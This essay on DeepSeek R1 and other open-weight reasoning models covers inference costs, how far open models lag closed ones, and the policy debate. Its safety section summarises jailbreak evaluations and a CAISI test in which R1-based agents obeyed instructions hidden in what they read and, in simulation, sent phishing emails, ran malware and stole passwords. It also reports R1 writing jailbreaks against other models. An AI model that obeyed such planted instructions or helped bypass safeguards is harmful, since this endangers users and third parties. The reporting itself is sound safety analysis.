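Software is a natural place to try this. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's operations on a chip. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete AI models. A program runs each kernel on five random inputs, compares the results with those of a reference version, and measures the speed. The table shows how often R1 wrote a kernel that was correct and faster than the standard version. In the last three rows, R1 had ten turns to improve each kernel.

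| What R1 could see | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Its previous code | 18% | 44% | 4% |
| Previous code and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| Previous code, test results and detailed timings | 43% | 72% | 18% |

Most of the improvement came from the feedback. On Level 2, seeing its own code again raised R1's score by 8 points, and adding test results and timings raised it by another 28. V3, the chat model that shares R1's base, gained little from the same feedback and stayed at 6% on Level 2. It did better with independent attempts, rising from 4% with one to 37% with 100, compared with R1's 36% on its first try.

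In February 2025, Nvidia's engineers connected R1 to a program that checked each GPU kernel the model wrote and created a new prompt for the next attempt. They ran this loop for 15 minutes per problem. Nvidia's *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* reports correct kernels for all Level 1 problems and 96% of Level 2 problems.

Comparing this result with the table makes it look more dramatic than it is, because Nvidia counted correct kernels whether or not they were fast. By that measure, R1 had already passed 90% on both levels within ten turns in the tests by Ouyang and colleagues. Nvidia also sells the chips that longer reasoning requires. Still, the extra time cost little. If the loop made one attempt at a time, R1 would have written at most 225,000 tokens in 15 minutes, even at 250 tokens per second, the top speed per user that Nvidia later announced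 for Blackwell. Those tokens would have cost about 50 cents at DeepSeek's price.

### A model that checks its own proofs

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning, but in November 2025 it released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that writes and grades proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training.

They collected 17,503 contest problems, used an earlier model to write proofs, and paid mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to predict these scores. The verifier could predict the right score but justify it with an error that wasn't in the proof, so they trained another model to check whether the reported errors existed. Finally, they trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as its reward. This model also had to score its own proofs, and it received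 a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for scoring a bad proof as correct.

For the hardest problems, the model begins by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times. It selects the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the criticisms from those checks, and writes an improved proof for each pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs.

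The search can cost $91 for the opening step and nearly $12,000 for a problem that runs for all 16 rounds. These estimates assume 10,000 tokens for every proof and every check, 64 checks for each new proof, and R1's token prices at launch. Although anyone could download the model, far fewer people could afford to use it this way on a long list of problems.

### Where extra attempts stop helping

More attempts cannot help if the model never produces a right answer. In 64 tries at each AIME problem, R1 found the right answer at least once for 27 of the 30 problems (90.0%). Choosing answers with a perfect checker would therefore have solved only one more problem than voting did. V3 failed all 100 attempts at each of 34 related tasks in Level 1 of KernelBench. DeepSeekMath-V2 left one olympiad problem unsolved despite a very large search. In such cases a user needs a better model or a better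 search method, not more spending on inference.

An unreliable checker sets a different limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

q / (q + (1 − q) × f).

If the model is right 1% of the time and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, only 17% of accepted answers are right. Running the model a million times doesn't change that figure. Reducing the checker's false-acceptance rate to 0.1% raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 91%, so the user would do better to spend money on improving the checker.

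A reader commenting on Kidd's post quoted an analysis, *Inference Scaling fLaws*, which found that if the checker is slightly imperfect, results on coding tasks can peak after about ten attempts and then get worse. The model solves the easy problems early, and further attempts at the hard ones mainly create more chances for a wrong answer to pass the checker.

Many tasks, such as writing, have no reliable checker. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that developers can train a checker for a new kind of task, but DeepSeek needed expert markers and a field where experts agree on what counts as an error.

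### One hard problem and a million users

If a user asks for 64 attempts at a problem and each takes 20,000 tokens, slightly more than R1 used on the hardest contest problems, the total is 1.28 million output tokens. The prompts add very little to the cost.

| Use | Output tokens | R1 at $2.19 per million | o1 at $60 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20,000 | $0.04 | $1.20 |
| 64 attempts | 1.28 million | $2.80 | $76.80 |
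| 64 attempts for each of a million users | 1.28 trillion | $2.8 million | $76.8 million |

Almost anyone who owns a computer could pay $2.80 for an important problem, and many could pay $76.80. But if a million people each spent $2.80 a day on R1, the total would be about $1 billion a year. At the speed Pounds gives, serving them would take more than 3,800 servers running day and night, with over 30,000 H200 chips, about 15 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Even with Blackwell chips at their top speed, it would take about 4,000 chips.

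The number of attempts matters as much as the number of users. With one attempt each, the same million people would need about 60 of the H200 servers. A company can therefore offer ordinary reasoning to the public fairly cheaply but has good reason to ration its most expensive settings. That rationing doesn't restrict someone who has the weights or a hosting account and wants to answer one difficult question.

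### Ord's argument and its revision

Three and a half weeks after R1's release, Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that open weights would matter less if progress came mainly from using more inference compute. Users would then have to pay for much of a model's ability on every task, instead of getting it with the weights. Ord concluded that open models could become "much less valuable for their users and also less dangerous".

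The same reasoning applies to theft. If training stayed at the level of GPT-4 while inference grew a hundredfold, a thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated was falling about fourfold each year. Anyone running the stolen model at scale would still have to pay for inference, by far the larger expense. Ord also expected users to become more unequal, since richer ones could buy better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference.

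*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a more cautious version published that October, says that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open weights, and drops the word "much" from the conclusion about their value. It also makes an exception for people seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who may need good performance on only a few tasks. If extra inference can raise a weaker model to the necessary level, more models become dangerous in their hands, so this kind of misuse could become easier.

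The revised argument fits the costs of running R1 better than the original did. Paying for inference is a serious burden for a company with a million customers, but someone who needs 64 attempts at one problem pays $2.80. The original argument was strongest for large-scale use, but Ord had applied it to open weights in general.

The value of R1's release also depends on what R1 is compared with. Ord compares a model that needs a lot of inference with an equally capable one that doesn't, and the first is clearly worth less to its users. But in January 2025, people could not download an equally capable model that needed less inference. Their other options were open chat models that reasoned far less well however much they spent on inference, so R1's release increased what they could do.

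### Kidd's prediction and its opposite

Kidd was wrong about R1 in predicting that reasoning models would be "harder to do anything with unless you are very wealthy". The 64 attempts in the example cost about a thousandth of the $3,000 per task that had worried Kidd, and the distilled models can run on a laptop. Cheap hosting was available on the first day.

Kidd was mainly thinking of later and stronger models running at full power, though, and DeepSeekMath-V2's search is closer to that case. At nearly $12,000 for a hard problem, the search would put off most individuals, but an organized group could find that much, just as it could have found $3,000, if the answer was valuable enough. High running costs are a much better defence against someone who wants to automate the work of thousands of people. At $2.80 each, 100,000 tasks cost $280,000, and at $12,000 each they cost $1.2 billion.

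The opposite prediction was that open weights would put dangerous reasoning within reach of anyone with enough computing power. R1 supports this prediction on cost, since a small group could easily afford the inference used in most of these experiments. The experiments are much weaker evidence about danger, because they all involved mathematics or code, where the model often succeeds and the user can recognize success far more easily than someone planning a poisoning could.

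## How far open reasoning models trail closed ones

When DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's customers had already been using reasoning models for four months. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It indicates how long a new ability stays with the company that first built it. Estimates for R1 range from about one month to more than four months, mostly because people measure the lag differently.

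### How to measure a lag

The usual method begins with a test, or an index that combines many tests. The researcher takes the open model's score and looks for the first public closed model that did at least as well:

lag = release date of the open weights − date a closed model first reached that score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this rule to the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. R1 was 130 days behind at release, a gap that goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

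One can also start from a closed model and count the days until an open model matches it. The two methods often give different results because the best closed score rises in jumps, and an open model's score can fall between the old best and the new one. R1's score did so on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar combined score from Epoch AI. The table compares that index with two of the tests on which OpenAI and DeepSeek reported results.

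| Measure | o1-preview, 12 September | o1, 17 December | R1, 20 January | Best model R1 had matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 | o1, after 34 days |
| Epoch index | 136.0 | 142.8 | 139.9 | o1-preview, after 130 days |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 | Neither |

R1 still trailed even o1-preview on graduate-level science. On Epoch AI's index, open models took 130 days to pass o1-preview and much longer to pass o1. R1's May 2025 update scored just below o1, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking passed o1 in July, 220 days after o1's December version came out. Yet Raschka's rule gives R1 a lag of only 34 days on the same index, because o1 was the first closed model to score as high as R1.

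The lag also depends on the starting date. It is 46 days instead of 34 if counted from 5 December, when OpenAI first launched the full o1. But OpenAI had published scores for o1 on 12 September, so the model existed inside the company at least 130 days before R1 came out. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when it was ready. DeepSeek had likewise previewed R1-Lite two months before it released R1's weights.

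Chance variation in the scores also makes the lag uncertain. Epoch AI gives R1 a range of 137.4 to 145.2 and o1 a range of 139.8 to 148.7. These ranges overlap so much that someone who counts statistical ties as matches could reasonably conclude that R1 did not lag behind o1.

### Estimates before and after R1

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. By Raschka's rule, however, the same model was only 71 days behind at release. In October 2025, Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until o1-mini.

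All three results can be right. An open model took 16 months to match GPT-4, but closed models improved fairly slowly in that time, so the open model was close to the best models of its day. It would therefore be a mistake to credit R1 with the difference between the one-year estimate and Epoch AI's later ones.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its next estimate, in May 2026, was an average lag of four months for the year so far. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as level if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When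 the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

Others arrived at longer lags. Clark, of Anthropic, put DeepSeek six to eight months behind in spring 2025. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

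p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the best Chinese and American models over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the ability scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

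### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed close to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about two months behind closed models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5. The percentages below come from CAISI's evaluation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 100 | 97 |
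| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering tasks | 81 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench, private | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer-security challenges | 71 | 32 |

Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers of open models train harder for well-known public tests, and warns that its own index may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

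The CAISI results can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from other causes. Models score close to 100% on the mathematics test, so the leader has little room to show an advantage. PortBench and the security challenges also require a model to work through many steps with software tools, and open models could be weaker at that for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

Other evidence suggests that long tasks are a real weakness. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it had the necessary skills but didn't use them reliably. On Raschka's general index,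 Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found a shorter lag on long tasks, 4.4 months. It used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the lag means that they can handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When closed models reach 12-hour tasks, open ones should manage about seven hours. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's four months.

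All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a lag counted from the release is 117 days shorter than one counted from the announcement. Outsiders can't measure the hidden part of the lag, which matters little to a customer choosing between available products but more to anyone asking how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

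### The gap in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on the Progress Index, with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model, with 368. Raschka estimates that Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by early December.

The model had not got any worse. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so figures for release day flatter open models. If developers released a new open leader every 90 days, and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be

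64 + 90 / 2 = 109 days.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Most of the open models near the top were Chinese, so a user who wanted American weights had to accept nearly twice the lag.

The gap is wider in computer security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with a closed model released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights were released. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months on offensive security tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, it found that this estimate had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag in October for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. A test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, also found a lag of about seven months.

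Open reasoning models appear to trail closed ones by two to four months on broad public indexes and four to seven months on security tasks. CAISI's eight-month figure is older and covers a different model, so it doesn't show where Kimi K3.1 Pro would stand on CAISI's private tests.

### Was R1 an unusually fast case?

The table applies Raschka's rule to Epoch AI's index for R1 and some of the open reasoning models that followed.

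| Open model | Weights released | Score | First closed model to score as high | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | o1, December 2024 | 34 |
| R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 162 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | o1, December 2024 | 231 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 229 |
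| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153 |

R1 has the shortest lag by far, partly by luck. If it had scored 3.2 points lower, it would have matched o1-mini and its lag would have been 130 days. The figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a poor measure of the best open models, since Qwen3 Thinking was already well ahead of it. But gpt-oss-120b does show that a model with less than a fifth of R1's parameters could perform about as well as R1 within seven months of R1's release.

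The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. On the Progress Index, however, R1's lag of 130 days is longer than that of either Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, and found that the gap peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Part of the decrease reflects open developers adopting o1-style reasoning, which V3 lacked.

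Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed how much such trends depend on the index. Dborin extended a straight line through the Intelligence Index results, and the projected gap reached zero on the date in the title. When Dborin did the same with 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* also found a noticeably different curve when it switched to Epoch AI's index. On 3 December, the best open model was three months behind on Raschka's measure.

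R1 therefore looks more like an unusually fast catch-up than the start of a permanently shorter lag. Reasoning training was new, the first gains came easily, and DeepSeek had a strong base model ready. Open models took longer to catch up with o3. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 passed it on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. This is roughly what Pilz and colleagues' performance effect implies. But R1 wasn't a one-time exception, because several other developers have since released open models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

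Open models could also stay the same number of months behind closed ones while becoming much more useful, and more dangerous in the wrong hands. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of them gives a misleading history. It also argues that people did not use R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many programming and agentic tasks.

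Heim and Pilz's "critical period", the time before many poorer groups can reproduce an ability, is longer than any of these lags because the best open models still need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. For abilities that models this small can reproduce, the critical period would be closer to a year than to the one to four months between o1 and R1.

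## What commentators concluded about open weights

When DeepSeek published R1's weights, it gave up the power to withdraw the model, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. Some commentators wanted society to prepare for models like R1 to become widespread, while others wanted governments to restrict the research that produces them. In Washington, R1 strengthened the case for American open models and later for keeping Chinese ones out of sensitive work. The urgency of these proposals depends on how much harm an open reasoning model can do, and researchers began testing R1's safety within weeks of its release.

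### What a downloaded copy lacks

On DeepSeek's own service, a keyword filter flags conversations, V3 checks the flagged ones against eleven safety rules, and the service retracts answers that break the rules. *DeepSeek-R1* reports tests with and without this filtering, so readers can see how much protection a downloaded copy lacks.

DeepSeek wrote 20 test questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The table shows percentages of all answers.

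| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek's claim that R1 alone is about as safe as GPT-4o holds for direct questions but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave almost three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. DeepSeek also says R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well, but without the filter, 28.9% of its answers on that subject were unsafe, the worst result of any model in the test.

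The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the closed models were tested with whatever filters their owners use. But DeepSeek also tested V3 without a filter, and it resisted jailbreaks far better than R1 did. DeepSeek advises companies that host R1 to add their own filter. A careful company can do this cheaply, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

### Why R1 did worse than V3

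R1 and V3 share a base model, so differences between them come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard, a text classifier, flagged 30% of R1's answers as harmful and 18% of V3's. The table converts the paper's percentages for each category into numbers of answers.

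| Category | Requests | R1, harmful answers | V3, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| Other illegal activity | 58 | 7 | 2 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **200** | **60** | **36** |

Half of the difference between the models comes from the 28 requests about weapons and drugs. The 13-to-1 result is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the sample is small and the category groups nerve agents with street drugs. On requests about misinformation and cybercrime, V3 complied almost as often as R1.

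Marjanović and colleagues ask whether reasoning training makes a model less safe, but they also point out that R1 had little safety training. Later versions suggest that too little safety training was the main problem. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compares the May 2025 update of R1 with the March update of V3 on 120 harmful prompts. R1 failed on 30.0% and V3 on 30.8%, a difference of one answer. With jailbreaks, the updated R1 failed on 39.6% of prompts and V3 on 66.7%.

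The visible chain of thought is another part of the explanation. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also rates R1 as riskier than V3 and notes that R1 exposes its reasoning. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench results without the filter, R1 scored 35% for safety when the judge saw everything it wrote, and 58% when the judge saw only the final answer. V3 scored 67%. R1 therefore sometimes wrote harmful material while reasoning and left it out of its answer, but a user who can read the reasoning still sees that material.

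DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench score to requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which Marjanović and colleagues did not include. The benchmark counts both reciting a Louis Armstrong song and explaining how to make a poison as failures, so the overall score doesn't show which kinds of request a model answered. The best-known score came from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, whose attacks succeeded with all 50 of the HarmBench prompts they tried on R1, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, often in excessive detail.

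### The American government's evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared R1, its May update and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The updated R1 did much better in the *FlagEval Findings Report*, probably because the two teams used different jailbreaks.

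CAISI also tested agents, programs that let a model take actions such as sending email. Attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

Hijacking endangers honest users, unlike a jailbreak, which helps someone misuse the model. A company could reasonably avoid R1 because of the hijacking result even if the model had no information about weapons to give.

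The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government clearly wanted it to serve a political purpose. But the evaluation's findings on jailbreaks agree with those of academic groups and with DeepSeek's own tests.

### Willingness and ability

These evaluations mostly measure how often a model agrees to answer. Whether the answer would help anyone do harm is a separate matter. Let w be the probability that the model answers a harmful request, and a the probability that its answer is accurate and complete enough to be of real use. The chance of getting real help from one request is then

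w × a.

The developer of a closed model can limit the risk by keeping w low. With open weights, a determined user can retrain the model until w is close to 1, so the danger depends almost entirely on a. The difference between R1 and V3 on weapons requests therefore matters less than it looks. V3 refused nearly all of them, but its weights were also public, so someone could have removed its refusals. R1's willingness matters more for casual users, who would take a refusal as final.

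None of the refusal tests measured whether a dangerous procedure from R1 would work; Llama Guard only classifies what a text is about. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that better reasoning makes the model's dangerous plans more feasible, and mentions explosives, but reports no experiment on this. Ball took the opposite view in January 2025, judging that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for "truly dangerous uses" such as large autonomous cyberattacks. This was also a judgement, although R1's weak recall of obscure facts somewhat supports it.

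Marjanović and colleagues tested one harmful skill directly by having R1 write jailbreaks and trying them on other models. Google's small Gemma 2 model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of direct requests and 73% of requests that used R1's jailbreaks. However, this skill adds little for someone who already has R1 and can remove its refusals.

A better test of whether a model is dangerous would be an uplift trial, in which researchers give novices a difficult task and compare those who can use the model with those who cannot. By spring 2025 the leading companies were running such trials on their own models. OpenAI reported that several of its biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That report covered Deep Research, which was built on o3, a more capable model than R1. R1's release therefore showed that a company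 could publish a strong reasoning model, but not that the model was dangerous.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) appeared 20 months after R1 and gave much stronger evidence about an open model. It found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build working cyberattack tools from start to finish without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Both w and a were high in this case. The team works for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

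### Using the interval to prepare

Heim and Huang concluded within days of the sell-off that AI capabilities would "inevitably diffuse". They wanted to keep chip controls to gain time, and to use that time to identify coming risks and build defences. Heim had helped to develop this position before R1. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Heim co-wrote, argues that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. It recommends reducing the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

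Helen Toner gave the fullest version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in April 2025. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

Toner's argument relies on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at a given time, and reaching it keeps getting more expensive. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The access effect makes that ability cheaper over time, and a gaming chip can often do what took a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier.

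Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem. Toner compares the problem to a world where nuclear bombs need less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs never became that easy to build, which is why inspections could work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar point about uranium, and adds that even with this advantage, nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

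Toner proposes making use of the "adaptation buffer", the period in which experts can see a dangerous ability coming but most people don't yet have it:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast.

If experts foresee an ability six months before a closed model has it, and an open model matches the closed one four months later, the buffer is ten months. Governments could lengthen it with better forecasts or by modestly delaying the release of new abilities in open models. Toner suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies improve their security.

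R1 supports Toner's premise that an ability spreads soon after someone demonstrates it, but gives less support to the claim that it does so "inevitably". Several companies could build reasoning models by January 2025, but the public could download R1 only because DeepSeek chose to publish it. If the few companies able to train strong base models stopped publishing them, a new ability could still reach rival developers quickly but take much longer to reach individuals. Toner's proposal for modest delays makes sense only if companies' decisions about publishing affect how quickly abilities spread.

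R1 also doesn't show whether the delay is long enough. It came out 130 days after o1-preview, and GLM-5.3 followed about five months after Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic says was the first to build such attack tools. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is Toner's strategy in practice, and it evidently achieved something in five months. But the vulnerabilities must also be repaired, and developing a new vaccine or building a national stockpile would take far longer.

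Toner admits that the buffer may prove too short. For example, somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Distillation from R1 had just done something similar in mathematics, giving strong reasoning to Llama models that Meta had published months earlier. In such a case, most of the warning time would be gone before anyone knew it had started.

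### Restricting the research

Connor Leahy drew a much more drastic conclusion from the same rapid spread in *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*. He argued that R1 involved no deep scientific breakthrough, only engineering tricks that other teams could easily repeat. Without restrictions, he believed, any American advance would reach other countries within months, including hostile ones such as North Korea. He concluded that an American lead would therefore be an illusion.

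Leahy defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as smart as any human. Leahy expected whoever built it to use it for AI research, which would produce systems far beyond human control. Leahy thought every country would lose if that happened, and so wanted an international ban on developing superintelligence, with countries monitoring one another as they do for chemical weapons.

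R1 is decent evidence for the first part. DeepSeek reproduced o1's main advance within months, and its method turned out to be simple. North Korea is a different case because DeepSeek had thousands of advanced chips and a strong base model. A poorer state could download R1 but could not have trained it. R1 is not evidence for or against the second part, about losing control of AGI.

The simplicity of the method also makes the ban harder to enforce. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips in little over a week, and inspectors could easily miss a run of that size. Leahy might reply that the ban is meant for the most powerful systems, which still need enormous data centres. Toner expressly excludes such frontier targets, and the risk of losing control, from the case against nonproliferation. Toner and Leahy therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Someone could consistently think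 it futile to keep a given capability from terrorists forever, as Toner does, and want to stop a few large projects from going further, as Leahy does.

### American open models

Ball treated R1 as a warning that the United States was neglecting open weights. In January 2025 Meta was the only American company publishing the weights of models near the frontier, and people in Washington mocked the company as often as they praised it. The previous year Congress had nearly passed the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of such models.

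Ball thought that, until dangerous abilities actually appeared, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Researchers can study how open models work, and some government offices and regulated businesses can hardly use closed ones because of restrictions on their data. Open models could also give the country that makes them lasting influence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, likewise backed American leadership in open models, and it ordered the CAISI evaluation.

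On a Just Security podcast in early 2025, Keegan McBride of Oxford University asked whether it was scarier that China had made R1 or that academics around the world had dropped everything to use it. He feared that much of the world would run on Chinese AI while the United States owned the most impressive models. Lauren Wagner of ARC Prize said that some large companies preferred open models because they could test them in their own systems instead of trusting a vendor's demonstration.

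On the same podcast, Heim doubted that models create much loyalty, arguing that many users would switch if Meta released a better one tomorrow. Data centres, phone networks and power supplies are much harder to replace, so a country that builds these abroad gains more lasting influence than one that gives away a model.

R1 confirmed that demand for open reasoning models was large and that a Chinese company could meet it. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. This figure cannot settle the disagreement between McBride and Heim, because people who try a model may still find it easy to switch to another.

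Leadership in open models does not reduce misuse either, because an American company would lose control of its published weights just as DeepSeek did. Ball supported open weights only if models lacked abilities such as carrying out large-scale autonomous cyberattacks, and GLM-5.3 came uncomfortably close to having them. By late 2026, Ball's position depended on how much risk the benefits of open weights could still justify.

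### Chinese models as a security risk

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

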